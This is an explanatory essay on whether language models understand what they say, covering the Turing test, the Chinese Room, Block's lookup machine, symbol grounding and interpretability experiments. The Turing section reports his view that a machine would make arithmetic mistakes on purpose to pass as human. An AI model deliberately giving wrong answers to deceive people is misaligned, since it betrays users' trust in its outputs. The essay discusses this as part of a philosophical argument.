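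A model trained in this way may care no more about the truth than a thermostat cares about the temperature. But a pocket calculator doesn't care either, and people are right to rely on its sums. If "indifferent" means only that a machine lacks concern, the word applies to every machine without a mind and doesn't help a user decide which answers to believe. It could also mean that the truth makes no difference to the output. Researchers can test that claim, and the answer varies with the model, its training and the question.

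## Could a machine act intelligently and understand nothing?

A pocket calculator gives correct sums without understanding numbers. It is harder to accept that a machine could discuss a sonnet or explain the terms of a lease without understanding any of it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether that is possible.

### The imitation game

In 1950 Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

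Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool only three interrogators in ten, compared with the five in ten who would be wrong if they guessed.

People usually read the test as an argument:

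1. We judge that other people think from what they say and do.
2. A machine that passes the test gives us the same kind of evidence.
3. So we should judge that the machine thinks, unless we hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offered the imitation game as a substitute. He also allowed that a machine might fail the game and still do something that deserves to be called thinking, though very different from what a person does.

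The game measures how closely a machine resembles a person, not how accurate it is. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but later in the paper he says a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. A chatbot could therefore confidently state a wrong answer and still do well in the game, as long as a person might have made the same mistake.

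Whether a machine thinks surely can't depend on how gullible its judges are. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that judges can err in both directions. They might reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one, as many people did with ELIZA.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) accepts that the verdict in a Turing test depends on the judge but still defends Turing. He compares the test to a television cooking contest, in which a judge who hates blue cheese marks down a blue-cheese dish that other judges love. "Credulous" judges chat with a language model and take it for intelligent, while "incredulous" ones, mostly experts, probe it for weaknesses. Rapaport thinks that models have passed with credulous judges but not, in general, with incredulous ones. He lists 18 things an expert might look for in a model, including initiative,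 concern for truth and the ability to carry out its own plans.

Rapaport warns that models may already do some of the things he says they can't. By October 2026, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues had written a graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, on systems that act, observe the effects and adjust what they do next.

Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent, because their perception affects whether they trust it. He once searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI summary merged two people with the same name, describing an American actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. Anyone who believed the summary would have treated the system as a knowledgeable person, whatever was going on inside it.

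This is a good reason to study how people react to chatbots, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot understands anything. We can't learn from people's reactions whether it will cope with an unfamiliar case, for instance. Rapaport also urges judges to err on the side of incredulity, which suggests that credulous judges get something wrong about the machine.

### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program could answer "no" by using stored information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers said such programs literally understood the stories.

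The philosopher John Searle (1980) disagreed. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which ones to hand out in response to others. The people outside call the writing they send in "stories" and "questions", and the writing he hands out "answers". The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them.

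The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese.
2. A person could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. Searle did not object to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

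Searle explains the result by saying that programs work on syntax, the shapes and order of symbols, while understanding needs semantics, what the symbols mean. The man has all the syntax he needs to answer the questions, but this doesn't tell him which character means "hamburger". Searle concludes that any meaning in a computer's output comes from the people who program and use it.

Searle wrote that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He thought an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, and that a different chemistry could perhaps produce those powers. But he claimed that running a program is never enough by itself to make a machine think.

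If the argument works, it applies to language models as much as to Schank's programs, because a person could in principle do a neural network's arithmetic by hand. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 needs about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take a person more than 4,400 years at one per second.

That is a reason to distrust the intuition that nothing in the room understands, though it doesn't refute an argument about what is possible in principle. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Waving a magnet does make electromagnetic waves, but a hand moves far too slowly to make visible ones.

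### Could the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the system made up of the man, the rule book and his notes does.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

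Block and another philosopher, David Cole, have argued that the memorising man would be more like two people in one head. If someone asked him in Chinese how tall he was or what he had for breakfast, the answers would express the memories and opinions of whatever character the program creates, not his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. On this view, if running the program creates something that understands Chinese, it isn't the man, so his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence that nothing understands it.

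Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute. He is right that the reply doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese. But his argument was supposed to prove that nothing does, and for that he needs more than the man's report about himself. His comparison with a stomach doesn't help much, because one could read digestion as a conversation only by inventing a code to fit it, while the room's answers to any question make sense in ordinary Chinese.

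### A robot and a simulated brain

Other critics accept that the room understands nothing but think a different machine might understand. In the robot reply, they propose putting the computer in a body with a camera and arms, so it can see hamburgers as well as receive the word for them. Searle points out that they are conceding that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also thinks the body adds no understanding. If the man took the computer's place inside the robot, the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and he wouldn't know that the symbols he sent out were moving an arm.

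The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that the Chinese room shows only that a man following rules is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. Another kind of link might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. Tim Crane argued that if the man started acting among Chinese people, he would probably soon work out what the symbols meant.

According to the brain simulator reply, a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain should understand Chinese if the speaker does. In response, Searle imagines the man operating a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, by following instructions about which valves to open. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He says the program has copied the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

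In this version the man's ignorance hardly matters, since he is only turning valves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the example now depends on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. The same intuition would count against brains understanding anything, because no single neuron understands English.

Another thought experiment makes Searle's view harder to defend. Imagine that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. She goes on talking exactly as before. If the chips only run programs and lack the brain's special powers, at some point her words stop meaning anything to her, although nothing she says or does reveals it. Someone can accept this without contradiction, but they should be able to say what she lost and when.

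### A machine that looks up every reply

Block described a different machine that behaves intelligently, and its lack of understanding is much harder to dispute. In his thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's remarks are always sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might base them on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it searches for a conversation that matches everything so far.

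Block uses the machine against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says:

1. The machine would respond sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour.
2. It isn't intelligent, because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence.

To support the second premise, Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from it. Similarly, a clever pun from the lookup machine would be the work of the programmer who thought of it.

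Nobody could build this machine. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, 50 from each side. Storing only one reply to each remark the judge might make would save a great deal of space, but not nearly enough, as the table below shows. In the last row, the judge has only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn.

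| What the machine has to cover | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible conversation | (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Every possible series of remarks by the judge | (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |
| The same, with 1,000 possible remarks per turn | (10³)⁵⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even the smallest version would need to store about 10⁷⁰ conversations on every atom.

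Block says his machine's impracticality doesn't matter, because he is arguing about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly, a thing with that capacity and no intelligence would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. His machine is not contradictory, so intelligence must be more than that capacity.

The impossibility of building such a lookup table matters a great deal, though, if we ask what a good performance is evidence of. A real machine that converses sensibly for an hour can't be relying on lookup alone. The test could still be misleading. Block suggests that a modest table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble.

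The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. One could therefore amend the definition to require sensible replies without such a search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition now depends partly on how the machine works inside.

### Are language models lookup tables?

Block's argument doesn't apply directly to language models, because they are too small to be tables of this kind. The 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 10¹² bits in a common format. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) makes a similar comparison with much shorter texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words. Older language models counted how often sequences occurred in their training text, so they were usually limited to sequences of about three words.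 A neural network can compute probabilities for sequences that weren't in its training text.

A language model therefore has to compress what it learns and compute its replies. It can still memorise passages, and when it repeats one it is much like Jones copying a grandmaster. But copying can't explain everything models do. Language models performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new and had no published solutions to copy.

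Block expects an intelligent machine to have ways of learning and solving problems, and he thinks its intelligence would then be its own, even though people had built it. He says his lookup machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

He doesn't think computing is enough either. He describes a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and he thinks it would only be imitating you. This example is less convincing than the lookup table, because nobody thought of the replies in advance. If the simulation produced a new argument, supporters of the brain simulator reply would say that the simulated person thought of it.

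### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

Even a machine that computes its replies might not know what its words refer to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one entry to another and never get from the symbols to the things they stand for.

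Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from the ability to pick things out through the senses. Other symbols can then be defined in terms of these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a definition that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then identify the first zebra they see. So by his argument, a speaker needs direct experience of only enough things to define the rest.

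In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. In their story, two English speakers are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them.

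The octopus manages small talk well. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply with general praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to fight it off. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and it has overheard nothing that would help it answer.

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
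2. A system trained only on text has access only to the words.
3. So it can't learn what they mean.

A current chatbot would probably give the islander sensible advice, because it has read far more about bears than two castaways would ever write, so the story is no longer a good prediction of what models will fail to do. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot still doesn't understand what it is saying. But if even a good answer in an emergency isn't evidence of understanding, the story adds little support to the premises, and a critic can reject the first or the second.

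In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Turing expected an examiner's follow-up questions to expose anyone who had only "learnt it parrot fashion". But a stochastic parrot recombines its training text, so it can produce new answers to those questions.

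Rapaport thinks the parrot comparison is a distraction. If someone asked what he was doing, he says, "firing neurons" and "writing an essay" could both be true answers. A model might likewise do other things by predicting the next token.

### Can meaning come from text?

One reply to Bender and Koller is that a word's meaning lies in its use, a view associated with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Parents and teachers can't inspect a child's private experiences, so they judge whether the child has learned a word by how the child uses it. On this view, a model that uses a word correctly in every context has nothing left to learn about its meaning. The view is most plausible for words such as "therefore" and "seven". Correct use of "hamburger" includes ordering one and noticing when the waiter brings something else, and a system that only reads and writes can't do all of this.

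Another reply is that words get at least some of their meaning from their relations to other words. This reply is based on the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to work from 1954. As Schüle explains it, the hypothesis is that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose we count how often three words appear near "drink", "hot" and "shovel" in a small collection of texts.

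| | drink | hot | shovel |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| tea | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| gravel | 0 | 1 | 9 |

If we treat each row as a vector, the cosine similarity is 0.99 for coffee and tea but 0.07 for coffee and gravel. Language models learn much longer vectors from far more text.

The octopus could make this table too. It would find that coffee is like tea without knowing that either is a drink, or what drinking is. The defender's best answer is that each new relation rules out some interpretations. A table of three words and three contexts could be about almost anything, but it is hard to see how more than one interpretation could fit all the relations among the words in millions of books. The two sides disagree about whether a system that has all those relations still lacks the meanings.

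Text also contains information about the world, because people write about things they have seen and done. Suppose one document puts two towns, Aldby and Brockton, 30 km apart in a straight line. A second puts Brockton 40 km from Carwell, and a third puts Aldby 70 km from Carwell. No document says that Brockton lies directly between the other two, but it must, because 30 + 40 = 70. A model that has to predict many such statements would do better if it worked out where the towns are. The second premise of the octopus argument is therefore misleading, because the system's input, though only words, carries information about other things.

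Experiments can test whether models build such maps. Even if a model has one, a sceptic can deny that it knows the map is of towns. But people also learn about most places by reading, and on Harnad's view they differ from the model because they have seen some towns.

### Images, tools and feedback

Many current models have access to more than text. van Duijn and colleagues use the term "large language model" for systems that may also process images, computer code and commands for tools. They define an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt. If such a model writes a program that calls a nonexistent function, the program fails and the model receives an error message, which is a kind of contact the octopus never had with the islands.

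This weakens the octopus argument as applied to these models, since they no longer learn from text alone, and it may also undermine part of the argument about parrots. Rapaport quotes Bender and colleagues' claim that a model's text can't reflect a reader's state of mind because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". He points out that, if so, a different kind of training might supply what is missing.

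The form of a model's input can't rule out understanding. Searle's answer to the robot reply still applies, because an image reaches the model as numbers, but light also reaches a brain as electrical signals in the optic nerve. A more practical doubt is how good the model's contact with the world is. Most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found on their easy questions came from misread images. A model can be shown coffee mugs through a camera and still be wrong about where they are.

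### Four demands on understanding

These arguments rarely oppose each other directly, because they rest on different standards for what counts as understanding. Some people require only the right behaviour, while others also require the right inner organization. The Churchlands, for instance, agreed with Searle that the room understands nothing, but they blamed the kind of program it uses and had more hope for networks that work like brains. Harnad requires contact with the world, and others require consciousness.

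Searle's position is the hardest to classify because it shifted. In 1980 he argued that understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, but his later accounts tied it closely to consciousness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his original argument doesn't directly support that link. Someone could hold that a program can understand language without being conscious. Harnad moved in a similar direction, arguing in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding.

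| What understanding requires | Who leans this way | Does a chatbot that answers well understand? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right behaviour | Turing; Rapaport, for practical purposes | Yes, or near enough | A lookup table could behave just as well |
| Right inner organization | Block, on intelligence; the Churchlands | It depends on how it produces its answers | Nobody has specified the right organization |
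| Contact with the world | Harnad in 1990; Bender and Koller; Fodor in 1980 | Not from text alone; perhaps with images and tools | It is unclear how much contact is enough, or what kind |
| Consciousness | Searle in later work; Harnad in 2012 | Only if it is conscious | Nobody can check from the outside |

The philosopher Georges Rey combined these demands in his description of a "modest mind" that perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and translates between ordinary language and its own internal code. He argued that we would have to explain its behaviour in the same terms as a Chinese speaker's.

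Block's machine makes it hard to argue that intelligent behaviour is enough for understanding. Requiring consciousness as well seems too strict, or at least nobody applies that requirement consistently. People say that a toddler or a dog understands some words without first working out what it feels. If understanding required a kind of consciousness that made no difference to behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured creatures that understood over creatures that only seemed to.

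That leaves inner organization and contact with the world, and researchers can investigate both. They can look in a model's activations for something like the map of the three towns, change it, and see whether its answers change. They can also compare models trained only on text with models that learned from images or from the results of their own actions.

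## What do experiments show about understanding in language models?

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of its usual reply that it had no physical form.

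Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use experiments like this to argue that language models have some forms of understanding. They look for understanding in how a model is organized internally. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects.

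| Tier | What the model connects | Evidence to look for | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A pattern in the activations that responds to the thing in all its forms, responds most strongly to nothing else, and affects the output | The Golden Gate Bridge pattern |
| State of the world | Concepts, joined into facts that may change | Activations that keep track of a situation and affect the output | A model trained on Othello moves |
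| Principled | Many facts, under one rule | A circuit that computes answers to new cases | A network that learned modular addition |

The bridge pattern does well on all three tests for a concept. It responded to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages, and to photographs of it. Its strongest responses were only to this bridge, so it wasn't a pattern for bridges or landmarks in general. The model's strange reply showed that the pattern could control what the model wrote.

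### A model that keeps track of a board

The best evidence for the second tier comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square now.

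In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on such lists. It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to continue games with legal moves. In one test, they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move, about a quarter of all possible games. The model still produced legal moves in those games, so it hadn't just memorised sequences.

Li's team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did badly, while more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. But a complex probe might work out the board itself from scattered clues, so it was unclear whether the model had done so. Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt by changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", which linear probes could read almost perfectly. These labels fit the task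 better because the model predicts moves for both players, and the rule is always to trap the other player's discs.

The most important experiment altered the model's internal representation of the board. Suppose D4 is black, E4 is white and F4 is empty. Black can play F4 because that traps the white disc on E4. If researchers change the activations so that E4 counts as black, F4 no longer traps anything in that row. After changes of this kind, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

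Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions for neighbouring squares were close together, roughly reproducing the grid. This is weaker evidence because they didn't test whether the model uses this arrangement, and Li's team had found some spatial structure even with probes trained on random data.

The Othello experiments show that a system trained only to predict the next token can learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. They don't show that a chatbot has a similar internal representation of a patient's illness or a country's economy. Othello has only 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information. Even in this simple game, the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end, perhaps because simple rules of thumb work well when few empty squares remain.

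### A network that adds by rotating

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer network on examples of such sums, without giving it the rule.

The network first memorised its examples, so it soon got all of them right but did poorly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

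When the team examined the network, they found that it turned each number into an angle. A full circle stands for 113, so 55 is a rotation of 55/113 of a circle, and adding 71 means rotating by another 71/113. The total passes the starting point and stops at 13, so the wrapping takes care of itself. To combine the two rotations, the network uses a formula from school trigonometry, where α and β are the angles for the two numbers:

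cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by how close it is to the combined rotation:

score for *c* = sum over *k* of cos(360° × *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113)

Here *k* is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as much. A larger *k* lowers the neighbours' scores but gives high scores to some numbers further away. The network solves both problems by adding the scores from five values of *k*. The table shows the effect for 55 + 71 with just two values, chosen for illustration.

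| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

With either value alone, the best wrong answer is only 0.002 behind. With both, it is 0.130 behind.

To see how the method developed, the researchers disabled either the rotation circuit or everything else at different points in training. The circuit formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. The sudden improvement came later, as the network lost those sums. It lost them because training penalised large weights, which favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers. Networks trained without this penalty didn't show the sudden improvement.

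This is strong evidence that a network can go from memorising examples to applying a general rule that nobody gave it. But there are only 12,769 possible sums, and the network saw its examples thousands of times. It can't explain the rule or use it to work out what day it will be in 100 days. Someone who thinks a pocket calculator understands nothing could say the same of the finished network. The learning is still more impressive than the result, because the network found its own method, while engineers had to build the calculator's method into it.

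Beckmann and Queloz make a related distinction between crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training and then applies, and fluid understanding, which would let it discover the principle behind a new kind of problem while working on it. The rotation circuit is entirely crystallized, because it stopped changing when training ended.

### Many methods at once

Larger models also do arithmetic with circuits, but less neatly. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used several methods in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, and another computed its last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

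Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and find it throughout language models. When Claude completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responded to "plays" and "sport" and raised the probability of sports in general, while another went from Jordan's name to basketball. The Othello model used rules of thumb alongside its internal representation of the board. Some were for particular squares, and others depended on how far the game had gone. Models also store some passages word for word.

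Unreliable mechanisms in a model can outweigh reliable ones. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of a syllogism, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. People have this bias too, and they often use shortcuts. But Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain many facts, while models seem to have little central control over their many mechanisms.

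If they are right, the question "Does the model understand?" has no single answer, even for one model. A model may add small numbers by a general method and answer a history question from memory, both in the same assured tone, and a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism it used.

### Facts without their consequences

Researchers can also test a model's understanding without looking inside it, by checking whether it infers what the facts it has learned imply. Someone who learns that Tom's parent is Mary also knows that Mary's child is Tom. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tested whether models make such inferences from facts they learn in training.

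Researchers built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, in which actions lead from one state to another. In one kind of world, "right" always undoes "left", so if going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 must lead to state 2. They trained small models on most of the transitions, then tested them on others that could be deduced from the training transitions and the rule.

When ordinary training showed the models every state along a path, they learned the transitions they saw but got fewer than 1% of the others right. When trained on the same paths with the intermediate states hidden from the input, they averaged 96% on three kinds of rule. Hiding the states forces a model to work out where each action leads. The Othello model had to do the same because lists of moves never show the board, which may be why it learned to represent the board.

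Language models behaved similarly. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on articles written in two ways. The ordinary phrasing had sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the alternative had sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models inferred combined relationships, such as grandparents, 0% of the time with the ordinary phrasing and 81% with the alternative. But in a test with smaller models, the models did not learn to infer a child from a parent with either phrasing. In the artificial worlds, accuracy also fell with longer chains of inference, from 95% when a transition followed in one step to 49% when it took two.

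These results show that a model can store facts without storing what follows from them. They are weaker evidence about a chatbot that has the facts in its prompt or can reason before it answers, because the tests required the model to have made the inference during training. The largest model tested also had only 14 billion parameters.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) name such cases after Potemkin villages, the fake façades that supposedly impressed a visiting empress.

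They argue that a short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will give the wrong definition and write the wrong poems. If everyone who could define a haiku correctly also applied the idea correctly, asking for the definition would be enough to test a person's understanding. But a model might misunderstand in ways that no person does, and then passing the exam would be much weaker evidence that it understands.

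Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write their own and edit existing ones for the concepts they had defined correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether its output was an example.

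| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The published rates for classification and self-disagreement are double these, because the researchers scaled them so that 100% means random guessing. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes the scaling for making the results look worse. That criticism is fair for those two rates, but the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

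Its more serious objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They offer examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, which are suggestive but don't show how often people go wrong. The psychology examples also came from Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were overreacting, and even experts might disagree about which biases the posts show. So the study establishes that a correct definition was a poor guide to what these models could do, but not that the gap was wider than in people.

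All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a related gap in two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were better at judging whether a given answer was acceptable than at listing the acceptable answers. On one set of problems, they scored 0.93 to 0.96 for judging, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower for listing and Opus 0.08 lower. Both had a large gap on programming problems. The researchers had switched reasoning off, which probably made listing harder. People can also recognise more correct answers than they can think of, so this gap is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a model's failure to rhyme.

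### Small changes to familiar problems

Researchers can also expose shallow learning by changing a well-known problem slightly so that its usual answer is wrong. Psychologists use a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. A person who has seen only the label will believe there is chocolate inside. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still gave the usual answer, that the person would expect chocolate.

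Keller and Eisenmann describe a reply by Pi and colleagues, who examined the models' errors on such stories. Many occurred because the models didn't infer that a person can see through a transparent bag, and the models often got the answer right when the story said so. On this view, the models could represent beliefs but lacked knowledge about objects. That helps explain the errors, though a person wouldn't need to be told what "transparent" implies. Other researchers wrote new stories that couldn't have been in the training data. On one set of forty, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children, and on another it scored about 10 percentage points below humans.

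The weakness had become much rarer by late 2026. In Kelly and colleagues' test, some wrong answers would still have been right for a more familiar version of the question, but GPT-6.2 Astra usually got all four variants of a question right every time. A system that matched questions to remembered answers could hardly do so well, so the remaining errors are better explained by a mixture of general methods and shortcuts than by pure memorisation.

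### The mathematics of 2026

Models that sometimes miscount coffee mugs have also solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to a new point by means of polynomials, such as

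(*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* + *x*²)

Subtracting *x*² again undoes this map. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. A map can be undone near any point where this determinant isn't zero. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the determinant of a polynomial map is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new.

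Alpöge's three-dimensional map has a constant determinant but can't be undone, because it sends different points to the same place. A routine calculation is enough to check this. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with a proof-checking program. They note that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

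QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers.

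### Retrieval, imitation and search

A model can't retrieve the solution to an open problem from its training data unless someone had already published it unnoticed. That is very unlikely for the Jacobian conjecture, because anyone who wrote the counterexample down could easily have checked it. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) adds a little evidence. A couple of days after the counterexample was announced, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied, in the usual assured tone, that the premise was wrong and the conjecture was still open. Claude was mistaken, but its answer suggests that it had not memorised the counterexample.

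Imitation is harder to rule out because the word can mean many things. The models learned their techniques from mathematicians' work, and their proofs surely combine known ideas, but mathematicians also learn from others and combine what they learn. If "imitation" includes finding a combination of known ideas that solves a problem experts couldn't solve, then imitation doesn't rule out intelligence.

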